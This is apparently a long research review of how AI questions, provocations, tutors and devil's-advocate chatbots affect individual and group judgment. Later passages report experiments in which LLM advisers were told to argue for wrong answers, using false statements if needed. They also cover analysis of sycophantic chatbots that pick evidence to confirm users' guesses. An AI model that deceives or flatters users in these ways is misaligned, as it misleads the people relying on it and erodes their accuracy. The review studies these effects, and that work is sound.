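The questions did not significantly improve accuracy (*p* = 0.302). Accuracy did improve significantly when participants saw the AI's confidence level alongside an estimate of how likely they were to choose correctly themselves (*p* = 0.004). With groups this small, the researchers could reliably detect only large effects, so the questions may have slightly helped or hurt. Chen and colleagues are also unclear about whether the questions helped people tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones, writing in one passage that the questions significantly improved this and in another that they made it worse.

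Its results on trust have a similar problem. According to the text, the questions significantly lowered both trust in the AI (*p* = 0.032) and the perceived complexity of the system (*p* = 0.008). But in the paper's results table, both figures belong to a different design, a chart comparing the AI's past performance with the participant's own. For the questions, the table shows smaller falls that were not significant (*p* = 0.100 for trust and 0.218 for complexity). The labels must be swapped in either the text or the table. Average trust fell after the questions on either reading, from 5.67 to 5.28 or from 5.06 to 4.28, but it fell with all six supports, perhaps because every group had just watched the AI make mistakes. The complexity result is even harder to use because Chen and colleagues describe ratings of about 6 as low complexity for one design and fairly high for another, so a lower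 rating may not mean that people found the system simpler.

The participants' comments are more informative than the averages. Two people who got the questions noticed that the AI had identified pizza on a plate that had none. One called it unreliable, and the other said the mistake made them want to pick the other meal. Because questions contain assumptions, these exposed an error that a recommendation alone would have hidden. If trust fell for that reason, the drop was justified.

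The questions in this experiment also differed from Danry's. The researchers told the AI to ask how parts of each meal might control, affect or raise blood sugar. An invented example is "How could the white rice in Meal 1 raise blood sugar?" Only someone who already knows about carbohydrates could answer this, and that person wouldn't need the question. Danry's questions only required people to reread a sentence in front of them. The two results are compatible if questions help people use knowledge they already have but do much less for people who lack it.

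### Written provocations in office work

Sarkar's proposal that AI should act as a provocateur left open how many provocations to offer and when. He and his colleagues at Microsoft Research have since tried it on shortlisting, a common office task. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people, most of them experienced with spreadsheets, a tool that suggests criteria for ranking the rows of a table. Half shortlisted charities for grants, aiming to favour children, and half picked bad films for a family film night. For 12 of the 24, each suggested criterion came with a provocation, up to two sentences in a yellow box pointing out a weakness in the criterion, for example that larger grant requests might not lead to greater impact or that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

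Each person worked on one task in a 90-minute session, thinking aloud while the researchers recorded them, and then filled in questionnaires and gave an interview. The researchers told them there was no correct shortlist, so the study could measure signs of critical thinking but not whether decisions improved.

The study found almost no quantitative evidence that the provocations helped. Participants who saw them produced more varied shortlists, which matters to the researchers because they worry that AI makes everyone's work alike. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the typical similarity between two people's lists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without for the charities, and 0.55 and 0.77 for the films. With only six people in each combination of task and tool, neither difference was statistically significant. Overall reflection scores were slightly lower with provocations and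 overall trust was slightly higher, but these differences weren't significant either.

Answers to four individual questions did differ significantly, in ways that should worry designers. Participants who saw provocations agreed less strongly that the task required knowledge of the subject and that they needed to understand the data and the criteria. They also agreed less that they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong (an average of 3.08 out of 5, against 4.08 for participants without provocations), and agreed more that the system "provides security". The questionnaires had more than 30 items, so one or two significant differences would be likely by chance, but these four are consistent with each other. Someone who sees a criticism under each suggestion may assume that the system has already done the checking, in which case a box meant to provoke doubt would make them trust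 the suggestion more.

Drosos and colleagues base their argument on what participants said while working, and those comments show that the provocations prompted some good thinking. One participant realised that judging charities by past performance would disadvantage new ones, which have had no time to build a record. Another wondered how many people had scored the films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and gave that criterion less weight. Even a provocation that someone dismissed as irrelevant could lead them to say what would be relevant. The researchers chose these examples and admit that they wanted provocations to work, though they tried to correct for this by considering opposing interpretations and discarding many of their early themes.

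The participants' complaints were specific:

- Several provocations stated the obvious, and one man or woman in the study was "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it".
- Some gave the reader nothing to do. One person wanted a button that would carry out the suggestion, and example rows showing where the criterion failed, because otherwise the text was "just noise".
- They could put off someone doing "a quick and dirty job", though the same participant thought them very useful on a large project.
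- People who knew the subject found that the provocations repeated what they already thought.

The complaints about time and stakes are more about the situation than the wording. Participants said they would think harder about giving away thousands of pounds than about choosing a film, but this system attached one criticism to every suggestion regardless of the stakes. Danry's participants did not have to decide how hard to think, because their whole task was to evaluate arguments, whereas an office worker is trying to finish something else.

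### Better answers with help, and skill without it

Most of these experiments tested people while the AI's question or criticism was on the screen. People can do well under those conditions without having learned anything. To measure skill, researchers have to test them on a new problem without the assistant.

Rani, Danry and colleagues tested this over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026). Of the 105 people they recruited, 67 finished the study and passed the attention checks. In the first session, and again two and four weeks later, participants judged four news items alone, each a headline with a picture, half of them real and half made with AI. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds each and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

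This chatbot gave its verdict directly. It ran on GPT-4o, searched the web and looked for signs of manipulation in the images. If the participant was wrong, it argued for the right answer with evidence, a method other chatbots have used successfully to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. If the participant was right, it confirmed the answer. The researchers had already removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so people could safely follow its advice.

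In 81% of the conversations that began with a wrong answer, participants changed their answer, and accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. But on new items that people judged alone after the chat, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The drop came almost entirely from fake items, while people recognised real news about as well as before.

Participants clearly did not gain a lasting skill, but whether they lost one is less certain. Their accuracy before the session's chat was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the confidence interval ran from −15.3 to +1.7, so there may have been no change. Most of the decline appeared just after people had used the chatbot, which suggests that they were tired or had stopped looking hard at the news after relying on the chatbot. The study also had no group that judged the news for four weeks without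 AI, so boredom with the task or harder items in the last session could account for some of the drop.

Participants judged their own progress poorly. Eighteen of the 67 began sceptical and ended up crediting the chatbot with teaching them, although the sample as a whole had not improved. Another participant said that the chatbot had checked the stories "so I was fairly passive in this process". A count of typical phrases in the transcripts found that signs of people agreeing with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5% between the first and last sessions. Asking users of a questioning assistant only whether they felt they had learned, as Hall and Hart did with their challenging chatbot, could therefore give badly misleading results.

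### Which conversations went with better unaided judgment

The researchers built the chatbot to persuade, but it also asked questions in many conversations. Rani and colleagues used a language model to label the chatbot's tactics, then correlated each tactic with people's accuracy on fake items. The table shows the correlations for judgments people made with the chatbot and for those they made alone afterwards. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

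| What the chatbot did | Accuracy with the chatbot | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | −0.18 | 0.29* |
| Probed further over several messages | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Pointed to flaws in the image | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Drew on the user's own experience | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Asked how confident the user was | −0.11 | −0.42* |
| Played devil's advocate | −0.56* | −0.24 |

In an exploratory analysis, Rani and colleagues found that guiding questions were associated with slightly worse answers during the conversation but better answers later. They suggest that such questions slow people down in the moment and support learning afterwards, but the evidence is much weaker than the pattern makes it seem.

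These are correlations from a study that did not assign the tactics at random. The chatbot argued with people who had started out wrong and agreed with people who had started out right, so its tactics depended partly on how good they already were at spotting fakes. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with participants' accuracy *before* the chat. Rani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people had learned from questions in earlier sessions. It could equally mean that the chatbot asked more questions of participants who were already better at spotting fakes.

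The samples are also small. The published percentages imply 48 cases, and the chatbot asked guiding questions in 40 of them, leaving only eight for comparison. The devil's-advocate figure comes from the six cases in which the chatbot took that role. The correlation between guiding questions and unaided accuracy barely passed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.047), in an analysis that tested many tactics against several outcomes.

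Asking people how confident they were was associated with the worst unaided judgment, which is surprising because designers are commonly advised to prompt users to reflect. The question may have unsettled people who had been right, or the chatbot may have asked it mostly of people who were already struggling. Testing these explanations would require randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks or one that tells, then testing both groups on new items without the chatbot. Danry's experiment used random assignment but tested people with the question in front of them, while the four-week study included the later test but did not randomly assign who was asked questions.

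### Tutors that withhold the answer

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or computers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their usual materials, with a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints and not the full answer.

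Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI.

Withholding the answer prevented the harm, but it did not produce the benefit that the practice scores suggested. A school that looked only at those scores would have concluded that the tutor more than doubled what its students could do. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

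The tutor's advantage over the ordinary chatbot came from more than its hints. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem, along with teachers' notes on common mistakes and how to respond to them. The ordinary chatbot had none of this and often got the mathematics wrong. The experiment shows that a well-prepared tutor that holds back answers is safer than an unprepared chatbot that gives them, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from holding back. A company that just tells its chatbot to ask questions, without teachers' notes on the problem at hand, is offering something closer to Chen's questions about meals than to this tutor.

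Those students also used whichever assistant the researchers gave them, in a supervised classroom. At home, they would choose for themselves. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 that responds with guiding questions, hints and short checks of understanding, and a student can turn it off mid-conversation. Whether such a mode teaches anyone depends on how many students turn it on and how many leave it when the questions become tiresome. Researchers can't measure this in an experiment that assigns tutors. A company would have to count how many study sessions end with the student switching to the ordinary mode and asking for the solution.

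There is reason to expect that many users would avoid the questions if they could. In the Turkish classrooms, students with the unrestricted chatbot often asked it for the answer. Buçinca's participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that did the most to stop them following bad advice. The office workers who tried provocations said they would skip them when in a hurry, as students with homework due the next morning usually are.

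## Chatbots as devil's advocates in group decisions

People working alone can skip a chatbot's questions when they become tiresome, but in a meeting everyone sees an objection, so the group has to answer it or visibly ignore it. Groups also particularly need objections, because members who disagree often keep quiet to avoid a quarrel or please a superior. One old remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whatever they believe. Researchers have begun to use language models in this role.

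### What human devil's advocates achieve

In a laboratory experiment published in 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a group to reach a strategic decision. In devil's advocacy, some members criticise the plan that the others propose. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also put forward a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. In the consensus approach, members talk until they agree. Both methods with built-in conflict produced better recommendations than consensus, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

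Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, attributed the better decisions to better use of members' individual abilities. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better recommendations than their members' individual average, but consensus groups did not.

The loss of satisfaction may depend on the form of the conflict. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Contrary to earlier experiments, participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with either devil's advocacy or consensus. People may mind criticism less when the critic offers an alternative. The office workers who tried written provocations similarly complained that some of the criticism gave them nothing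 to act on.

Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in a 1990 meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy did better than an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk conclude from more than 20 years of research that groups perform better with either technique than with expert advice that nobody challenges. A group that receives a recommendation from an AI is in much the same position as one that receives an expert's report.

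### Assigned and sincere dissent

In 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared appointed devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed, and found that the sincere dissenters stimulated the group's thinking more. This is a problem for any chatbot whose position comes from its instructions, because it resembles an appointed devil's advocate.

Assigned dissent could be weaker than sincere dissent because people may argue badly for a view they don't hold, or because listeners may discount an argument they know is part of a role. A language model probably avoids the first problem, since it can argue fluently for almost any position, but it does not avoid the second.

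Listeners are partly right to discount objections from an assigned devil's advocate. In a hypothetical example, a colleague who has studied the figures objects in 60% of cases where the group is wrong and 20% of cases where it is right. Her objection triples the odds that the group is wrong, so a group that had put the chance of a mistake at one in four should now put it at one in two. An advocate instructed to oppose the majority objects every time, so the fact that it objected is no evidence that the group is wrong. Although such an advocate is not calibrated, the group can still benefit from the content of its objections if members can judge the reasons it gives.

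*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes from earlier research that playing devil's advocate can threaten a person's acceptance by the group. A chatbot has no career or friendships at stake, so giving it the role spares people that risk.

### Opposing the AI or the majority

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a devil's advocate chatbot in groups that already had an AI adviser. They had earlier found that groups follow an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones, more readily than individuals do.

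The 350 participants worked online in 120 groups, nearly all of three people, and judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, members first made their own predictions from a short profile. They then saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and voted again, and the majority decided. The researchers had excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences from RiskComp's training data. It was right on 37.5% of the cases in the pool that involved such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

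Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, all running on GPT-3.5-turbo. Each version was either *static* or *dynamic*, and opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the view that most members had initially held. The static advocate posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing afterwards. The dynamic advocate used the language model to check each message. If the writer was analysing the case and sided with the position the advocate had to oppose, it replied with a sentence or two questioning their reasoning. The researchers told participants in advance that a devil's advocate would take part, and a red skull marked its messages.

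Only the dynamic advocate that opposed RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate (*p* = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points, which is roughly one more correct decision for every two groups. This was one of twelve comparisons with the groups that had no advocate, so the result could plausibly be due to chance.

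Chiang and colleagues take higher accuracy to imply more appropriate reliance, since a group scores well if it follows RiskComp when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. They also measured separately how often groups accepted correct and wrong recommendations. None of the four advocates significantly reduced the number of wrong recommendations that groups accepted. The static advocate that opposed RiskComp seemed, if anything, to make groups accept more of RiskComp's correct recommendations (*p* = 0.062), although one would expect an opponent to have the opposite effect. Perhaps groups trusted a prediction more after three objections had failed to persuade them it was wrong.

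Accuracy improved mostly for the kinds of defendant in RiskComp's training data, with no reliable improvement for the kind absent from that data, where groups most needed a warning. Chiang and colleagues point out that the language model had RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training data. It could raise the question of whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, as it did in one group, but it could not identify which predictions were suspect.

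The advocates that opposed the majority had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the language model's arguments were not persuasive enough, or that opposing the group's view lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. The dynamic version produced shorter discussions when it opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp. Only 17 groups had that version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

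### Better decisions and lower opinions of teammates

Groups whose dynamic advocate opposed RiskComp made the most accurate decisions, but their members rated their own success lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for those with the static version. They also rated the information from their teammates as less useful (3.82 against 4.41) and less precise (3.94 against 4.39) than groups without an advocate did. Other workload measures hardly differed.

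Participants did not turn against the chatbot. They felt they had collaborated more with the dynamic advocates than with the static ones, and rated the dynamic ones higher for quality. Satisfaction with the advocate was about the same for all four versions, and its ratings did not depend on whether it opposed the AI or the majority. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort within the group. If so, the members blamed each other, much as the human groups of 1986 became less willing to keep working together. A company that looked only at the chatbot's ratings would miss this discomfort.

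In the chat logs, groups that faced the dynamic advocate that argued against RiskComp wrote about 200 more words than groups without an advocate. Some members praised its questions, but it sometimes repeated an argument or kept asking for facts that the profiles did not contain, and people began to mock it ("Let the devil dance by its own", one wrote) or ignore it.

### One junior among three seniors

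Chiang's participants were strangers with equal standing. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied a setting in which disagreement could be costly. They put 96 people in South Korea into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. Role descriptions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. (Everyone received the same pay in the end.)

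Each group made one decision without AI and one with a GPT-4o chatbot that joined in after every eight messages. In one version, the chatbot produced its own counterarguments. It was instructed to begin by agreeing with something and then gently raise a question, which is close to conversational receptiveness. In the relay version, the junior could also send the chatbot private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion. It still produced its own counterarguments, so that the others could not tell which objections came from the junior. Everyone knew an AI was taking part, but only the junior knew about the relay.

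The table gives average ratings out of 7.

| Rating | Junior, no AI | Junior, AI counter-arguments | Junior, relay | Senior, no AI | Senior, AI counter-arguments | Senior, relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 | 5.40 | 5.83 | 5.36 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 | 5.85 | 6.33 | 5.83 |
| Outcome is valid and reliable | 4.04 | 4.83 | 3.50 | 5.49 | 6.06 | 5.50 |
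| Had influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 | 5.58 | 5.92 | 5.83 |
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 | 5.78 | 6.17 | 5.81 |

When the chatbot made its own counterarguments, juniors were significantly more satisfied with the process and the outcome, had more faith in the outcome and felt less marginalised. They did not feel significantly more influential or more comfortable speaking. Seniors' ratings changed much less in both versions. One junior said the chatbot's objections made the atmosphere "more fluid" and led them to reconsider the seniors' view.

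The disagreeing assistant made people happier with the discussion, which is encouraging. But the tasks had no right answer, so the ratings do not show that the decisions were better. The groups also followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, so the juniors were more content with decisions that mostly still went against them. An employer could use such a chatbot to make consultation feel fairer without changing any decisions.

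### Why relayed dissent backfired

Juniors who used the relay, which was meant to protect them, felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied than they did without any AI. They typed more text with it (about 709 characters on average, against 578), but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Interviews with the participants suggest the main cause was that seniors often ignored the chatbot. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored the chatbot's own counterarguments, but when seniors ignored a relayed message, the junior who wrote it knew that their own idea had been dismissed. Some juniors also disliked the chatbot's formal rewording of their ideas, had to wait for its next turn, or worried about who would be responsible if a relayed argument changed the decision. Writing privately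 while following the public discussion added to the strain.

Nemeth's result suggests a further reason. Sincere dissenters do the most for a group's thinking, and the junior was one, but the relay made the junior's dissent look like a machine's routine objections. Seniors could not tell that a colleague had looked at the same candidates and reached a different conclusion. Several participants told Lee and colleagues that they might have paid more attention to the messages if they had thought a person wrote them.

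Juniors also trusted the version with its own counterarguments more than the relay version, rating the statement "I trust that the devil's advocate agent presents opinions fairly" 5.58 for the former and 4.00 for the latter. Seniors gave the two versions almost the same rating (4.69 and 4.78), and they had no reason to rate them differently because they did not know about the relay.

Only 12 juniors used each version, so the averages are rough. Lee and colleagues point out that real workplaces would normally tell everyone what the system can do. Seniors who knew about the relay might take the chatbot's messages more seriously, or try to guess which ones came from the junior.

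### A facilitator that knows when to object

A devil's advocate that objects to everything soon becomes predictable. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave groups a problem with a right answer. Devil's advocacy was one of three things an AI facilitator could do.

The task was a *hidden profile*, in which the group has enough information to find the best option but no single member does. Three people had to choose among three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four and the others had three each. For each candidate, all three members saw the same four ratings, and each also saw two that nobody else did. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate. The group could be sure of the answer only if members shared what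 they alone knew, but groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

The facilitator ran on GPT-5. Whenever someone posted a message, the model scored from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or play devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, the facilitator took that action, and otherwise it stayed silent. The score for devil's advocacy rose when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives, and fell when they were already disagreeing. The model's only information about the candidates' ratings came from what people said. In some groups everyone saw the facilitator's messages, and in others each member had a private facilitator.

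Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either version of the facilitator. This is the clearest improvement in judgment from any of the group studies. But the researchers excluded 42 groups in which someone didn't cast a final vote. If the facilitator annoyed some people enough to make them leave, the exclusions removed the groups that liked it least.

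It is unclear how much of the gain came from devil's advocacy. Nearly every participant received a summary, while 76% of those with a shared facilitator and 56% of those with a private one saw a devil's-advocate message. The model also chose when to object, so groups that received objections differed from groups that did not. Separating the effect of objections from that of the facilitator's other two functions would require giving some groups a facilitator that only objects.

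It is also unclear how the facilitator helped. With the shared version, groups disclosed more of the private information about the best candidate (2.3 items on average, against 1.7 without a facilitator). With the private version, the increase was not significant, yet these groups did just as well. Both versions made groups more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate, right or wrong. Because a group scored only if all three members voted for the right person, the facilitator could have raised scores by bringing members to agreement, even if they had learned little.

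A breakdown of the votes supports this suspicion. In some groups, the ratings members knew after the discussion gave at most one of them a clear reason to prefer candidate A. These groups still voted unanimously for A in 6 of 28 cases without a facilitator, 15 of 33 with a private one and 10 of 23 with a shared one. Córdova and colleagues' analysis was exploratory and the numbers are small, but some groups seem to have reached the right answer without pooling the evidence for it. They might converge as easily on a wrong answer when the first person to speak up has misread the evidence.

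### Satisfaction with the facilitator

After the task, participants rated the facilitator on a five-point scale. They rated the shared version higher than the private one for satisfaction (by 0.37 points), willingness to use it for similar decisions in future (0.31) and feeling that they had collaborated with it (0.56). People with private facilitators disliked that their teammates were getting different messages. Ratings of whether the facilitator had raised useful alternatives did not differ significantly between the two versions.

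Groups without a facilitator had none to rate, so these scores show which version people preferred, not whether they would rather have worked without AI. Córdova and colleagues found no significant differences on the questions all groups answered, which covered mental effort, frustration, mutual respect and the flow of the discussion. Groups in this experiment made better decisions without the lower opinions of teammates that Chiang's most accurate groups reported. A facilitator that also summarises and encourages people, and objects only when agreement comes too quickly, may cause less friction than a constant opponent. The tasks also differed, and sharing ratings gives people less to quarrel over than predicting a stranger's crimes.

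### Announcing the role in advance

When a chatbot disagrees without warning, people may conclude that it is biased, as participants in one-to-one political chats did with chatbots that disputed their views. They may also conclude that it has misunderstood them or thinks poorly of their judgment. If they know beforehand that its job is to argue the other side, they have an explanation that doesn't reflect badly on them or the chatbot. They are then less likely to see an objection to the plan as a fault in the chatbot, so they might lose less trust in it.

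The same explanation makes the objection easier to dismiss, because a group that expects the advocate to oppose every plan can ignore it without asking whether it is right this time. Announcing the role might therefore protect trust but reduce influence, which would suit a company that wants to keep its users but not a group that needs to change its mind. Nemeth's comparison of assigned and sincere dissent concerns influence on thinking, so it supports the claim about influence more directly than the claim about trust.

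None of these three studies tests the effect of announcing the devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues announced it to every group that had one. Lee and colleagues told everyone that an AI was taking part and varied where its arguments came from, but did not compare announced with unannounced opposition. In the study by Córdova and colleagues, participants knew they were dealing with an AI, but its prompt told it not to name the kind of intervention it was making, so its counterarguments were unlabeled. Comparing results across the studies cannot isolate the effect either, because the tasks, language models and frequency of objections all differed.

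Researchers could use the hidden-profile task to test the effect of the label directly. The same facilitator would decide when to object, and some groups would see its objections under the heading "devil's advocate" while others saw identical messages without the heading. Researchers could then compare how much members trusted the facilitator, how often they changed their votes after an objection, and how often they chose the right candidate. Some objections would have to come after a group had settled on the right candidate, because an unlabelled objection might be more likely to make members abandon a correct choice.

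## Correcting users on questions that have a right answer

An objection can talk people out of a right answer as well as a wrong one. On questions with an answer key, simple arithmetic shows which effect is larger. Suppose a user holds many true-or-false beliefs and a share *p* of them is right. An assistant disputes a share *h* of the wrong beliefs and a share *f* of the right ones. When it disputes a belief, the user yields with probability *a* if the belief was wrong and *b* if it was right. Yielding means switching from true to false or the reverse, so the share of right beliefs changes by

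(1 − *p*) × *h* × *a* − *p* × *f* × *b*.

The first product is the share of beliefs that the assistant corrects, and the second is the share that it spoils.

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and gives in to half of all objections. For every hundred beliefs, an assistant that disputes 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones corrects 12 and talks the user out of 3.5 that were right, raising accuracy by 8.5 points. An assistant that disputes everything corrects 15 but talks the user out of 35 that were right, lowering accuracy by 20 points. These numbers are illustrative, but a contrary chatbot could do more damage in this way than a flattering one, which would leave accuracy unchanged.

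An assistant that improves one user's accuracy can lower another's. If *a* and *b* are equal, the user in the example gains only if the assistant is more than 2.3 times as likely to dispute a wrong belief as a right one. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, it must be more than 19 times as likely. The assistant that raised the first user's accuracy by 8.5 points is only eight times as likely, so it would lower the expert's accuracy by nearly three points.

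### How often people yield

Only experiments can supply values for *a* and *b*. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that allow an estimate of both. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say when it was half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, though day five is tempting. Participants got only about half of the questions right.

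They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false statements if necessary. On the last question the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, so participants who had been right heard a case for the wrong answer, and those who had been wrong heard a case for the right one. The rate of yielding in the first group estimates *b*, and the rate in the second estimates *a*.

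| Adviser and participant, last question | Gave up a wrong answer (*a*) | Gave up a right answer (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, participant unsure (experiment 1) | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-5, participant confident (experiment 4) | 78% | 63% |
| Another person, participant confident (experiment 4) | 65% | 33% |

The unsure participants gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones, and their accuracy on the last question went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. Some of this switching would have happened without persuasion, because people who are nearly guessing often change their answers. Jones and colleagues put the switching rate expected by chance at about 40%.

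Confident participants did better. In the fourth experiment, where they were about 90% sure of their answers on average, accuracy on the last question rose from 50% to 61%. The formula predicts a similar gain of between 11 and 12 points across the whole group, with 7.5 points for GPT-5 and 16 for a human adviser, assuming that half the answers are right, every answer is disputed, and participants yield at the rates in the table.

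The human advisers persuaded fewer people but did more good, because participants mostly resisted them when they argued for a wrong answer. They were worst at defending a false claim, succeeding only 26% of the time, when they had given the right answer themselves in the initial survey. GPT-5 had less trouble with false claims. This comparison is tentative, because the difference between GPT-5 and the human advisers in how much arguing for the right answer helped them was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.271).

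For the user who is right 70% of the time, these rates imply that a more persuasive adviser does much more harm if it objects to everything, but adds little if it chooses its objections well. If they objected to everything, GPT-5 would lower that user's accuracy by about 21 points and a human adviser would lower it by about four. If they objected to 80% of the user's wrong beliefs and 10% of the right ones, GPT-5 would raise accuracy by 14 points and the human by 13.

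People who were more confident were less likely to give up their answers, mainly when those answers were right. Jones and colleagues pooled the language-model conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's earlier record could not affect the comparison. They estimated that people who were 50% sure gave up a right answer 82% of the time and a wrong one 83% of the time. At 90% confidence, the figures were 60% and 77%. Someone who is confident and right may know enough to spot the flaw in a false argument. But participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. In those cases, they are probably about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one, so the outcome depends on how well the assistant chooses which answers to dispute.

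Discussion seems to give true answers their advantage over false ones. In the third experiment, some participants saw only one line stating which answer the AI considered correct, instead of having a conversation. In the earlier rounds, participants who got no feedback on their answers followed these hints 25% of the time when the hint was true and 32% when it was false, so true hints were no more persuasive than false ones. In conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%.

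The researchers also had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Advisers that flattered the participant in their opening message had about two and a half times the odds of succeeding (*p* = 0.003). Advisers that acknowledged the participant's view succeeded less often, but this association disappeared after controlling for the other tactics, and advisers may have acknowledged a view more often when they met resistance. The tactics were not randomly assigned, so neither result shows that a tactic caused the outcome. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, consistent with Buçinca's experiment on meals, but self-rated expertise in the subject made no clear difference.

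These rates may be higher than they would be in everyday use. The advisers had instructions to win, participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the researchers measured beliefs right after each conversation. The four-week study of fake news also suggested that people who accept a good correction may not learn to spot the next mistake on their own.

### What a track record does

People are less easily persuaded by an assistant that has often been wrong, but it can still mislead many of them. Jones and colleagues varied how often an assistant was right on the first four questions. In their first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%.

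The second experiment left out the correct answers, and the advisers' track records no longer made a difference. The three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of participants. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to learn the correct answers or not. For the last question, it used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among students who conversed with the adviser and had learned the answers, a previously reliable adviser talked 67% out of their correct view, and an unreliable one 21%. Among those who conversed with the adviser but had not learned the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

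Most chatbot users are closer to the group without feedback. Someone who asks about a historical dispute may never learn whether the reply was right, and someone who asks about a career move learns years later, after many other things have affected the outcome.

Trust in the models was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, while the human advisers persuaded 50%. GPT-5's record then made a large difference, as it persuaded 90% after four right answers and 55% after two. A good record barely helped the human advisers (51% against 45%), perhaps because their poor explanations undermined the trust they had earned.

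Participants' ratings of the advisers did not always predict their behavior. In the first experiment, they rated the adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, defined as how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, yet 61% had just followed it. In the fourth, they rated GPT-5 as more likeable and reliable than the human advisers. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap between trust and influence in personal advice. A company could therefore be wrong to conclude from a fall in stated trust that its users have become careful.

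### What happens when the assistant only confirms

The formula leaves out changes in the user's confidence. It counts an assistant that disputes nothing as harmless, since *h* and *f* are both zero. But in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University showed that even a perfectly rational user becomes surer of a wrong idea if a chatbot selects evidence to fit it.

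The argument is about a user who is trying to discover a rule and tells the chatbot their best guess. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and replies with examples that the true rule produces, so with enough examples the user converges on the truth. A sycophantic chatbot replies with examples that the guess would produce. Across many such users, the examples appear exactly as often as the users expected, so the average degree of belief in each rule doesn't change, but each user sees repeated confirmation and becomes surer of their guess.

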